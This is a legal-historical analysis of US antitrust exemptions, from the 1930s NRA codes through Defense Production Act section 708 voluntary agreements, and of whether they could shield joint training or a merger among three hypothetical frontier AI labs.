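In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions of the owners of a Brooklyn business that sold live chickens to butchers. The convictions were for breaking New York's poultry code, partly by underpaying workers and letting customers pick out individual birds. The Court held that Congress had let the president and trade groups make law with almost no standards to guide them, and that Schechter's local sales lay outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. The decision ended the codes less than three weeks before the Act was due to expire.

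*Schechter*'s commerce holding would pose little problem for a law about frontier labs, which sell nationwide, but its limit on delegating legislative power still matters. If Congress let the president exempt any combination of AI companies he considered useful, an opponent would cite that limit, though the Court has upheld almost every such grant of power since. A statute would be safer if it specified which combinations qualified and what the president had to find before exempting them.

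The codes also went further than the War Industries Board against companies that refused to cooperate. In variant 3, a code could have bound Lab C to rules that A and B had written, but it could not have forced C to sell itself to them.

### The 1941 clearance letters

By early 1941 the United States was rearming, and defense agencies wanted manufacturers to meet and plan production. Many manufacturers hesitated because of Thurman Arnold, who had run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division since 1938 and had prosecuted defendants as varied as oil companies and doctors. Time reported that year that manufacturers trying to follow the government's lead were afraid he would prosecute them.

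They had good reason to want something in writing. A year earlier, in *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court had refused to treat officials' informal encouragement as immunity. On April 29, 1941, Attorney General Robert Jackson sent identical letters to officials at two defense agencies, setting out how companies could cooperate without risking prosecution. Hamilton, in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, reprints the terms. Hamilton was then head of the Antitrust Division's defense section. The procedure had four steps:

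1. The agency decided whether it needed an industry committee, which was to represent the whole industry.
2. The committee collected information and gave advice. It could not set policy for the industry or pressure any company to comply.
3. The agency cleared the general plan with the Justice Department.
4. The agency, with its general counsel's approval, sent written requests to individual companies. The committee could not send them.

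Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for what they did in good faith within those requests. He kept the right to ask a court to stop a practice that harmed the public, if the companies continued it after a warning.

The War Production Board, which took over industrial planning in January 1942, continued the procedure. According to Hamilton, its officials called the committee meetings, presided over them and kept complete minutes. Companies could meet without an official only to prepare information or recommendations that the board had requested.

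Companies often cooperated in ways that antitrust law normally treats harshly. Hamilton's list includes arrangements to make fewer cars, use less tin and cork, and share aircraft patents. In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, extended the procedure to small manufacturers that wanted to pool their machines and bid together for military work. Makers of household washing machines used it to convert to war production, and local pools formed in places such as Toledo and Ypsilanti.

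These pools look like variant 2, since their members worked on a joint contract but remained separate companies. But unlike a group of small machine shops, which had little power over prices, the three labs would have a great deal.

A modern version of Jackson's letter would still help the three labs. It could specify which staff may meet, what they may discuss and who must approve each step. Like any other federal promise not to sue, it would not stop customers or states from suing.

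Hamilton also reports that, as shortages grew, agencies relied more on formal orders and less on informal arrangements. A company that follows a binding statutory order does not raise the same antitrust problem as one that makes an agreement with its rivals. If the government had the power to allocate chips, it could send some of Lab A's supply to a joint project without asking the labs to agree.

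### Certificates with the force of law

On June 11, 1942, Congress gave companies much stronger protection in a law mainly about helping small businesses get war work. Section 12 let the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the attorney general, certify that an act by one or more companies was "requisite to the prosecution of the war" (U.S. Congress, 1942). The companies had to be acting on the chairman's written request or approval. Once he certified the act, nobody could bring a prosecution or civil case over it under the federal antitrust laws.

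The section therefore protected companies from lawsuits by customers as well as from prosecution. In return, the attorney general had to publish every certificate and report to Congress at least every 120 days. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but acts that companies had already carried out under it stayed protected, even after the section expired.

Section 12 protected "any act or thing", which is broad enough to include one company's purchase of another. The labs could have argued that a certificate protected their merger permanently because they completed it while the certificate was in force. But a merged company goes on making decisions for decades, and if the combined lab later cut off independent toolmakers to monopolize their business, a plaintiff could argue that this was a new act no certificate covered.

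Section 12 also mentioned only the federal antitrust laws, so a state might have tried to sue under its own. Congress repealed the section on July 25, 1947, and let outstanding certificates run for at most another six months (U.S. Code, 2011). It remains a useful model because it shows that an immunity law can fit on less than a page.

### The petroleum committees

Roosevelt set up a separate system for oil in May 1941, when he made Interior Secretary Harold Ickes responsible for coordinating petroleum. In June the attorney general agreed to apply the clearance procedure to Ickes's recommendations. Ickes divided the country into five districts, each with industry committees, and later added a national council of executives, the Petroleum Industry War Council.

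The committees helped the government manage production, refining and transport. Early in 1942, German submarines were sinking tankers along the East Coast, so companies that normally competed had to share railroad tank cars, terminals and pipelines. The government also paid for two long pipelines from Texas to the Northeast, known as the Big Inch and the Little Big Inch. A company set up jointly by the oil firms built and operated them, but the government owned them until it sold them after the war.

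The pipeline company is the best wartime match for variant 2. It was a joint entity that did one job with government-owned equipment, while its parent companies kept selling oil separately. A federal department could similarly build a data center and ask Labs A, B and C to run it for military work. This would be much easier to defend than having the labs train all their commercial models there.

The wartime oil agency closed in 1946. The National Petroleum Council soon succeeded the executives' council and could only advise the government.

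### Postponing antitrust cases

Clearing new cooperation did not affect cases Arnold had already started. He had made some concessions before the United States entered the war. In 1940 he paused a suit against 22 oil companies over their pipelines while defense officials studied its effects, according to Time's *Thurman's Kampf*, but he had promised only to give the officials' opinion some weight.

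By March 20, 1942, Arnold had to make further concessions on enforcement. He, Biddle and the secretaries of war and the navy sent Roosevelt a joint memorandum under which the Justice Department and the military would review every federal antitrust investigation and lawsuit. If either military secretary wrote that a case would seriously interfere with the war, Biddle had to postpone it, although he could appeal to the president. The memorandum excluded fraud against the government and required officials to make each decision public.

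Roosevelt approved the plan the same day. His letter, later titled *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War* (Roosevelt, 1942), is narrower than that title suggests. He wanted a separate finding for each case and warned that nobody should escape eventual prosecution. The legal basis was the government's control over its own cases. That October, Congress suspended the deadline for bringing antitrust prosecutions so that companies could not escape by waiting.

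O'Keefe quotes two counts of the affected cases. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in early 1943 that Arnold had lost 21 cases to the arrangement, including at least five against the du Ponts and two against General Electric. Bernard Hollander, a longtime Antitrust Division lawyer, recalled "something like twenty-five", but he joined the division several years after the war and was repeating what others had told him. Hollander also remembered an executive order that stopped most antitrust work until June 30, 1945. The document was not an executive order, but his description of its effect is understandable because the military used its veto so often.

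Arnold objected that antitrust enforcement could help win the war. In *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency*, a speech to California lawyers, Arnold (1941) called the Sherman Act the government's main tool for removing restraints on production. Hamilton made the same case, noting that fifty-six corporations held about three quarters of military supply contracts by value and that their managers feared being left with too much capacity after the war.

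Synthetic rubber was Arnold's best example. Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company I.G. Farben had divided their markets before the war. Standard gave Farben its process for making butyl rubber, but the German government stopped Farben from sharing its know-how for making Buna, another type. Then Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber.

Arnold's division sued, and Standard settled in March 1942. The settlement required Standard to license the rubber patents for free to anyone who wanted them during the war. According to O'Keefe, the settlement was part of a bargain in which Roosevelt agreed to suspend other investigations. Time's *Bone for Business* likewise reported that the president had waited for Arnold to finish with Standard before announcing the postponements.

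The rubber case shows that a lawsuit can increase the supply of something the military needs, but it does not show that all of Arnold's cases would have done so. Preparing a defense takes up executives' and engineers' time, and some of the disputed conduct had nothing to do with weapons. Still, the people judging that burden were not always neutral. Stone complained that many officials in the War and Navy Departments were corporate lawyers and bankers protecting former clients.

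Arnold's last fight was over freight rates. His division had drafted indictments against two transport groups. Joseph Eastman, the head of wartime transportation, objected, and the military departments agreed with him. They would allow only the prosecution of labor leaders and others accused of using a strike to raise rates. Arnold and Biddle refused to bring the case on those terms. Arnold left in 1943 to become an appeals court judge.

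Prosecutors did return to some of the old cases. They had indicted General Electric in August 1940 over a cartel in tungsten carbide, a hard material for cutting tools, but the trial did not begin until 1947. A court found the company guilty the next year. Hollander recalled many postwar suits over international cartels and price fixing. In one, the Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that Timken, a maker of roller bearings, had illegally divided world markets with British and French companies.

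The postponements did not merge any companies or approve future conduct. A similar arrangement for Labs A, B and C would delay a federal case but not a private one such as *Buist*. Delay would also matter more in a merger case than it did for General Electric. Prosecutors can prove an old price-fixing agreement from documents, but the labs' merger would become harder to undo each year.

### From Aramco to the Iranian consortium

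One postwar oil deal did combine ownership. Aramco, which held the rights to Saudi Arabia's oil, belonged to Standard Oil of California and Texaco. In 1946 the companies later known as Exxon and Mobil negotiated to buy 30 percent and 10 percent of it. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a Senate subcommittee's 1975 report, quotes a warning from Mobil's general counsel, George Holton. He thought the deal would leave seven companies in practical control of the Eastern Hemisphere's crude oil reserves, and that a court might treat this control as an antitrust violation in itself.

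Holton and two other company lawyers went to see Attorney General Tom Clark that December, and in January they brought him draft contracts. He raised no objection either time, and the companies signed in March 1947. Antitrust Division staff didn't begin analyzing the papers until the following year. The recommendation was to take no action, because a case might interfere with foreign policy and national security.

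An internal memorandum had suggested a more competitive option, which was to sell Arabian oil to several smaller companies. This would have given more American companies a stake in the region without adding two giants to Aramco's owners. The government never made the companies in the Aramco deal explain why this would not work.

The Aramco deal is closer to variant 1 than any wartime committee was, since it permanently changed who owned a major producer. But Aramco's four parents remained separate companies that sold oil under their own names. The companies had also proposed the deal themselves, with diplomatic help from the State Department.

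The next crisis began in 1951, when Iran nationalized the oil operations of the company now called BP. Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil, and Western Europe needed supplies from elsewhere. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed voluntary agreements, which are arrangements among companies that the government sponsors and can shield from antitrust suits. The State and Interior Departments wanted to use one so that American oil companies could coordinate shipments. The Justice Department and the FTC objected, but Truman approved the agreement, which ran until 1952. According to O'Keefe, the companies negotiated a clause saying it would not require them to break earlier commitments.

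Those earlier commitments worried antitrust officials. An FTC staff report in October 1951 had described a worldwide oil cartel, and in June 1952 Truman ordered a grand jury to investigate seven major companies. The State Department soon wanted five of them to help restart Iran's oil industry. At a National Security Council meeting in January 1953, the Justice Department argued that the cartel's agreements were "in effect private treaties" and that the government should decide matters of national security itself. Truman ended the criminal investigation a few days later. He told officials he was relying on General Omar Bradley's assurance that national security required it. A civil suit followed in April.

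In August 1953 a CIA-backed coup removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, and the Eisenhower administration pressed the companies to form a consortium. The companies already had enough oil. They said they would join only in the interest of national security, and they insisted on antitrust immunity. O'Keefe reports that the Justice Department agreed, even though it was unclear whether it could grant immunity outside the Defense Production Act. To avoid contradicting itself, the department then dropped the parts of its civil suit that concerned oil production and refining.

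BP took 40 percent of the consortium, Shell 14, a French company 6, and five American companies 8 percent each. In 1955 each of the five gave up one percentage point to a group of smaller American companies. The members produced Iranian oil together and sold their shares of it separately, so the consortium was a joint venture, not a merger. The main complaint was that it kept the largest oil companies in control of the region, with no change in policy toward them in return.

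The consortium is the closest of these arrangements to what the federal department wants in variant 2. The government asked rivals to pool production, and the rivals could bargain for protection because the government needed them more than they needed the project.

In a private agreement that became public only in 1974, the members used a formula that held total output below what the members most eager for oil wanted, and charged extra to any member that took more than its share. A customer should watch for similar rationing of computing power in the labs' joint project, because it might leave Lab C unable to offer a faster service even if it wanted to.

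### The Middle East Emergency Committee

A revised version of the 1951 voluntary agreement remained in place for future emergencies. In January 1956 the acting attorney general wanted to withdraw approval, arguing that the agreement's harm outweighed its value to defense. Under pressure from defense officials, he let it continue with new antitrust safeguards. O'Keefe reports that the government and the companies secretly agreed that the safeguards would cover only information gathering, not emergency operations.

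The emergency came that year, when Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in July and the canal closed during the British, French and Israeli invasion in the fall. Tankers from the Persian Gulf had to go around Africa, and there were too few to meet Western Europe's needs by the longer route. The companies had drawn up a plan of action for carrying out the voluntary agreement. The plan created the Middle East Emergency Committee, through which 15 American companies could pool their resources.

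Attorney General Herbert Brownell approved the plan reluctantly. A November report by the N.Z. Press Association, *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss*, quotes him as saying it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances". The government activated the plan between November 7 and December 4, a period that the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Suez Crisis* covers in detail. O'Keefe notes that the immunity was legally questionable.

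Senators soon asked whether the companies had taken advantage of the crisis. American crude oil prices rose sharply in January 1957, and two Senate committees held joint hearings. The U.S. Senate's *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957) includes documents on the emergency committee, oil prices and the government's civil suit. The U.S. Senate's *Review of Voluntary Agreements Program under the Defense Production Act* (1957) contains the formal account Congress received of the emergency committee's work through June 1957.

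In 1958 the Justice Department brought criminal charges against 29 oil companies over the price increases. A judge acquitted them in 1960, so the case does not prove that they used the crisis to fix prices. The companies had official approval to share tankers, but prosecutors still investigated their pricing from the same period.

The emergency committee's work ended after the canal reopened in spring 1957, and its members could go back to using their own tankers. Three labs that had pooled their computing for a similar period could take back their chips just as easily, but each would leave with the same new model and a good idea of how the other two planned to build the next one.

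## Defense Production Act voluntary agreements

The American oil companies that pooled tankers during the Suez crisis relied on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, as others had in 1951. The section is still in force, though its protection is now narrower. It lets the government bring rivals together, approve an agreement between them, and give them an antitrust defense that works against customers and states as well as federal prosecutors. That defense would protect Labs A, B and C far more than a promise not to sue. But Congress designed section 708 for companies that cooperate for a limited time, and no one is known to have used it for a merger.

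### From a threat to an approved agreement

Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, contains section 708 and its procedure:

1. The president finds that circumstances "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to programs that prepare for it.
2. The president can hand the rest of the work to a Senate-confirmed official, such as a cabinet secretary, who becomes the agreement's sponsor.
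3. The sponsor issues rules on how companies may develop and carry out agreements. The attorney general must approve the rules, and the public can comment on them.
4. At least ten days before talking to the companies, the sponsor consults the attorney general and the FTC. The talks can't start without the attorney general's approval.
5. The sponsor chairs the meetings at which the companies draft the agreement. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and the sponsor keeps a word-for-word transcript.
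6. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for national defense and sends a copy to Congress.
7. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or with none at all.
8. The attorney general publishes that finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the agreement can take effect.

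A plan of action, which spells out how the companies will carry out the agreement, needs the same certificate and finding.

The president's finding is easy to make, because a threat that "may" exist is enough. For AI, a president could cite the theft of model weights or a shortage of computing power. Putting rules in place takes longer. *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers only nuclear energy companies. A department that wanted an AI agreement would have to write its own rules or try to use the older ones from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the president can let the sponsor skip the ten-day consultation and publish the rules later, but the attorney general's finding is still required.

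That finding looks like the main safeguard. The attorney general must find that no milder arrangement would work, but need not find that the benefit to national defense outweighs the harm to customers. The attorney general works for the president who wants the agreement, and has delegated the job to the head of the Antitrust Division, so a determined president could probably get the finding. A customer who sued later might still challenge the finding, since the antitrust defense covers only agreements that officials approved "in accordance with this section". It is uncertain how closely a judge would examine the attorney general's reasons.

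The labs cannot start the process themselves, because the antitrust defense applies only to agreements that the president initiates. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies seeking legal protection for a coordinated slowdown instead asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

### Working under supervision

Once an agreement takes effect, a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out, and the Justice Department and the FTC can also send people. Under the Energy Department's rules, the department calls each meeting or approves it in advance. The companies must keep all related records for five years, including their messages to each other and to anyone else in the industry. Officials can inspect these records. Outsiders may attend the meetings and read the transcripts unless the department restricts access,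 for example to protect classified information or trade secrets. Anyone who thinks officials are wrongly withholding a transcript can sue for it in federal court in Washington.

These rules suit a committee that meets once a month, but they would be awkward for a training run in which hundreds of engineers from three labs might work in the same data center and exchange thousands of messages a day. The Energy Department's wording covers meetings held to discuss problems, set policy, recommend actions or make decisions needed to carry out the agreement. Two engineers working together to fix a failed chip are arguably holding such a meeting. The labs would want a plan of action that described the daily engineering in detail and reserved formal meetings for larger decisions, such as how much computing power each lab would contribute.

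An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the attorney general renew their certificate and finding. Either of them can change or end it in writing at any time after consulting the other and the FTC. The companies lose protection for anything they do after that change or termination. The Energy Department's rules let any company leave by giving written notice.

### What a company has to prove

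A company that a customer, a state or the Justice Department sues must prove several things to use the defense:

- It was developing an agreement that the president initiated, or carrying out one that officials had properly approved.
- It complied with section 708 and the rules issued under it.
- It kept to the terms of the agreement or plan of action. If it was carrying out an agreement, the conduct must also have been specified in the approved documents or within their scope.
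- The president or the sponsor authorized the agreement and actively supervised it.

The plaintiff can defeat the defense by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) lists the absence of such a purpose among the things companies must show, but the statute puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The burden matters because a company's purpose is hard to prove.

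White & Case lawyers Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, suggest that the exception might apply only to conduct that was meant solely to break the law and fell outside the approved agreement. That reading relies on the word "solely", which isn't in the statute, and would make the exception almost redundant, since conduct outside the agreement already has no defense.

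If a hospital sued Labs A, B and C for training a model together under an approved plan, the labs could defend themselves with the plan, the attorney general's finding and the meeting transcripts, and they would probably win. If their sales chiefs had also agreed on prices in private after a meeting, the defense would not cover that agreement, because the plan did not mention prices and no official supervised the conversation. The labs could also lose the defense because of a government mistake, for instance if the attorney general never made the required finding.

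The defense applies to criminal and civil cases under the federal antitrust laws and "any similar law of any State". The wartime certificates of 1942 mentioned only federal law. The defense probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer-protection laws. The Congressional Research Service points to litigation over generic drug prices, in which a court let plaintiffs bring both antitrust and consumer-protection claims about the same alleged price fixing. Toto and colleagues argue that section 708 should block consumer-protection claims used as substitutes for antitrust claims, because otherwise plaintiffs could easily get around it. That is a sensible policy, but the Congressional Research Service's reading fits the text better, since section 708's definition of "antitrust laws" leaves out unfair or deceptive practices.

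Section 708 also gives companies a defense in some breach-of-contract suits. Lab B could use it if a paying customer sued because the lab took away its chips during an emergency, when they were needed for the approved plan. The lab would still have to do what it could to limit the customer's losses.

### How Congress narrowed the protection

The original section 708, enacted in 1950, was much more generous to companies. It let the president exempt from the antitrust laws any act he had requested under a voluntary agreement. According to Toto and colleagues, the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and military trucks.

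| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Created immunity for acts the president requests under a voluntary agreement |
| 1969 | Removed a limit that had confined the exemption to military equipment bought by the Pentagon |
| 1975 | Replaced the immunity with a defense, and made companies prove good faith |
| 1991 | Dropped the good-faith test, and required active supervision by the government |
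| 2009 | Lengthened agreements from two years to five, and widened their permitted purpose |

The 1975 change was the most important. A Senate report that year warned that antitrust immunity "should never be granted except in language that limits and narrows" it. Congress added most of the procedure that companies must now follow, including the transcripts and the attorney general's finding that an agreement less harmful to competition would not work.

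Toto and colleagues call today's defense stronger than the 1975 version because a company no longer has to prove its own good faith. They are right about that change, but the 1991 law made the defense harder in other ways. A company must now show that its conduct was within the scope of an approved document, and it depends on officials to supervise the agreement properly.

The 2009 change to the act would make it easier for an AI agreement to qualify. Until then, agreements had to serve defense through preparedness programs and by expanding production beyond what civilians needed. A joint effort to train a better model might not have qualified. Now an agreement only has to help provide for the national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

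### Section 708 when the rest of the act lapses

Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap spending law that the president signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times but has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and for several weeks in late 2025.

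Section 708 is one of four provisions of the Defense Production Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). An approved agreement between the labs would therefore keep its antitrust defense even if Congress missed the December deadline to reauthorize the act. The government would lose other tools during a lapse, including the power to issue new contracts with a priority rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The act's definition of "national defense" would also expire, which might give a plaintiff an argument against any new agreement that officials approved during the lapse.

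### Masks, nuclear fuel and munitions

Section 708's most prominent recent use was during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump authorized health and homeland security officials to arrange voluntary agreements. FEMA published a draft of one that May, and the agreement took effect in August. It set up a committee, led by a FEMA official, through which companies could share information about shortages and future demand and cooperate in making and distributing medical supplies.

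FEMA limited the antitrust defense to acts that a FEMA official oversaw and approved, and a company had no protection for what it did before joining the agreement or after leaving it. The companies needed to coordinate because a distributor might send spare masks to one city while a hospital in another ran out, but they could do this without merging.

The nuclear fuel consortium is larger in scope. An executive order told the energy secretary to seek agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies, so that the country would have enough fuel for its reactors. The Antitrust Division made the necessary finding on an updated agreement on April 17, 2026, and the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes three committees:

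- Material Sufficiency covers mining and milling uranium, converting it and enriching it.
- Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization covers making fuel, recycling it and using it in reactors.
- Human Mobilization covers the workforce, supply chains, and economics and finance.

The notice repeats the statutory test and reports that the agreement passed. It does not explain which milder alternatives officials considered or why they would have failed. If the law requires no more than that, the need for a finding by the attorney general will not obstruct many agreements. The companies must still follow the Energy Department's rules on meetings and records. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* promises continued monitoring. It calls the protection "a limited antitrust defense", and the law firm Steptoe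 also warns companies that the protection is not absolute immunity.

The next case involved munitions. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), President Trump found, in one paragraph, that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might threaten the national defense. He then delegated the power to arrange agreements to the secretary of war.

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had been pushing for this for nine months. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* quotes him as wanting suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude". A plaintiff could quote that remark as evidence that the companies meant to break the law. Cadenazzi's plan was more modest than the word "collude" suggests. He wanted to bring the makers of solid rocket motors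 together to discuss how to approach the market, now that 10 to 12 companies wanted to make them. They might also discuss engineers, materials, electronics and the time it takes to certify a new part.

The memorandum let the Pentagon start that process but did not approve any agreement. The aim is nearly the opposite of a merger, since Cadenazzi was trying to work out how to use a dozen suppliers. In all three programs, the companies talk, plan and sometimes divide up work, but they remain separately owned.

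### Could "carrying out" an agreement include a merger?

Lawyers for the labs would start with the words "any action taken to develop or carry out" an agreement. If an approved agreement called for A to buy B and C, the purchase would be an action to carry it out. Section 708 has no exception for mergers. As Toto and colleagues note, the antitrust laws it covers include the Clayton Act, which contains section 7. They also use the phrase "business combination" for what a government sponsor might support, although the rest of their paper is about companies that collaborate.

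When officials terminate an agreement, the companies lose protection only for what they do afterward. If the merger was a single act completed on the day the deal closed, the labs could also argue that it remained lawful after the agreement ended.

They could also point out that Congress expected some concentration. The attorney general and the FTC must each study whether voluntary agreements "create or strengthen monopolies" or injure small businesses. Congress required these studies and an annual report instead of banning agreements with those effects.

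These are respectable arguments, but the rest of section 708 fits a merger badly. The companies in an agreement must be reasonably representative of their industry, and they meet under supervision and adopt plans of action together. Once A, B and C had merged, there would be no separate companies left to do this. The Energy Department's rules also give every participant the right to leave, but that right would be of no use to Lab B after its staff and customers had moved to the combined lab.

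The five-year limit is the biggest difficulty with treating a merger as a way to carry out a voluntary agreement. Congress required officials to decide every five years whether the country still needs an agreement and whether a milder one would do. If a merger counted, officials could make a permanent change on the first day, and there would be no separate labs to go back to at the five-year review. It would be odd for Congress to require supervision of every meeting and then let companies escape all further review by merging.

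The reference to the Clayton Act doesn't prove much either. Besides mergers, the act restricts exclusive dealing and shared directors, and it lets private plaintiffs sue for treble damages, so Congress had good reason to include it even if it never thought about mergers.

Judges also tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Philadelphia National Bank*. The statute gives some support for a narrow reading here, because it denies companies any antitrust immunity or defense under the Defense Production Act beyond what section 708 specifically provides. The three modern programs all left the participants as separate companies, as did the 1951 oil agreement and the Suez tanker pool, so the labs would be the first to try to merge under section 708. The lack of precedent doesn't prove that such a merger is impossible, since the government may never have wanted one.

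A court would probably refuse to treat a full merger as a way of carrying out a voluntary agreement. Smaller transfers are less clear. If the labs agreed to train one model for the military, and C sold A an unused data center to make the training possible, the sale would be part of the joint work. A court would be much more likely to accept that sale than a deal that ended C's existence.

Even if the court accepted the merger, the combined lab could be sued over it in the sixth year, after the agreement had expired. In the DuPont case, the Supreme Court judged a stock purchase by its likely effects decades later. A customer could similarly argue that the harm came from the lab's continued control of B and C after the agreement expired. The lab would reply that the original purchase had a complete defense. No one can be sure who would win. The defense would clearly not cover new conduct, such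 as cutting off independent toolmakers or buying Lab D.

### Testing the three variants

In variant 1, the department could ask the president for a finding and invite all three labs to draft a merger agreement. Together they have 90 percent of sales, so they would easily count as representative of the industry. But Lab D, hospitals and software firms could attend any open meeting and submit written objections. The attorney general would then have to find that nothing milder than a merger would work, and the joint project in variant 2 would be milder.

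The labs' boards might also hesitate, partly because nothing in section 708 expressly cancels the premerger filing. The larger risk is that the labs would close an irreversible deal relying on a reading of section 708 that no court had accepted. If a court rejected that reading three years later, they could face treble damages and an order to separate businesses that had long since shared their code.

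Section 708 suits variant 2 much better. The labs could agree to train a frontier model together for up to five years. A plan of action would list the chips, staff and data each would contribute, and it could leave pricing and sales to each lab and let any lab withdraw. Justice Department officials would attend the meetings where the main decisions were made, and the labs would have a strong defense against a suit over the training itself.

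Customers would still suffer some harm, because they would have fewer distinct models to choose from and could not recover damages for the joint training. The attorney general could reduce the harm by insisting that the labs remain free to train their own models as well. That would be an obvious, less anticompetitive alternative, and the labs would need a good reason to refuse it, such as a shortage of chips.

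Expiry of the agreement would be manageable in variant 2. The labs could keep selling the model they had built, because each would hold its own copy. They would need a renewal or another legal basis to continue planning the next model together or to keep a promise not to compete in training.

Variant 3 has the same problem as variant 1, and the case for necessity is weaker. Lab C can decline to join, since section 708 contains no power to compel it. At the drafting meetings, C could put on the record its offer to do the same work under contract. If A and B used their agreement to deny C chips, C would argue that they had gone beyond the plan or had acted for the purpose of breaking antitrust law.

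### Orders a company cannot refuse

Other parts of the act give the president compulsory powers. Title I lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2020 President Trump used Title I to direct General Motors to make ventilators. The president can control a material's distribution in the civilian market more broadly only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the country can't otherwise meet its defense needs without serious disruption.

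The government might be able to use these powers to buy a large amount of computing time from Lab C and have its work done first. A hospital whose service slowed down as a result would have difficulty getting damages from C, because section 707 protects companies that comply with orders issued under the act. That protection does not cover antitrust claims, since only section 708 creates a defense to those. The order would therefore not give C a defense if it secretly agreed with A on what to charge the government.

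A priority order leaves C's shares, models and data centers with their owners. Title II of the original act gave the government power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. The plan in *AI 2027* to seize data centers under the act therefore has a weak basis in current law. The government might try to achieve part of the same result by allocating computing capacity, but it would be hard to justify a permanent transfer of ownership that way.

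In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted mass surveillance. Officials also warned that they might cancel Anthropic's contract or label it a supply chain risk if it refused.

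The government could have used the act to force Anthropic to adapt its model without built-in safety limits, or to remove ethical restrictions from its contract. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Grantham-Philips that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Dodge and others said that a company could resist an order for a product it did not already make, or an order on unreasonable terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the government might try to overrule such objections and that the dispute could end up in court.

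Dodge expected the government to lose such a case, and this seems right for an order to build a new version of the model. An order to supply the government first with the existing model would be much closer to the act's normal use. The Pentagon also weakened its position by threatening to call Anthropic a security risk while suggesting that the military could not do without the company's model.

The dispute was about what Anthropic would supply and on what terms. The Pentagon took a broad view of its powers but was not proposing to give Anthropic's models or shares to a rival. But threats can also make a company consent, and Dodge thought the administration was counting on pressure to make Anthropic give in. A federal department could put similar pressure on Lab C to sign a voluntary agreement, and section 708 has no separate test of how freely a company agreed. Signing would bring Lab C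 into the joint project but would not settle whether the agreement could include a merger.

The government can also use the act to invest in companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The company cited Title III, which provides financial help for defense production, as the legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) calls such investments novel and notes that Title III does not explicitly authorize them.

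A House committee has approved a bill, H.R. 7688, that would stop the government from using the act to acquire a stake that would bring its total holding in a company to 15 percent or more. The bill, which was not yet law in August 2026, would also limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Neither the current act nor the bill would let the government take a controlling stake in Lab C from shareholders who refused to sell.

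## State action immunity

State action immunity has already let close rivals merge into near-monopolies. No one is known to have tried such a merger under section 708. "State" here means one of the fifty states, so the federal government can't provide this immunity by arranging a merger. For Labs A, B and C to use it, a state such as California would have to adopt the merger as its own policy and then supervise the combined lab.

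### From raisins to wine

In 1940 California ran a program to prop up the price of raisins. Growers could sell 30 percent of their crop on the open market and had to hand over the rest to a body that controlled the supply. If the growers had arranged this among themselves, it would have been an illegal cartel. A producer and packer named Brown sued the state's director of agriculture, W.B. Parker, to stop the program.

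In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's raisin marketing program. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone saw no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to stop state officials from carrying out their legislature's orders. But he added that a state can't protect companies just by authorizing them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their actions lawful.

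The Court turned this limit into a test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California made wine producers and wholesalers file their prices with the state, and forbade wholesalers to sell for less. The U.S. Supreme Court held that private companies have immunity only if they meet two conditions:

- **Clear articulation:** the state has clearly adopted the restriction on competition as its own policy.
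- **Active supervision:** the state itself supervises how the companies use the freedom it has given them.

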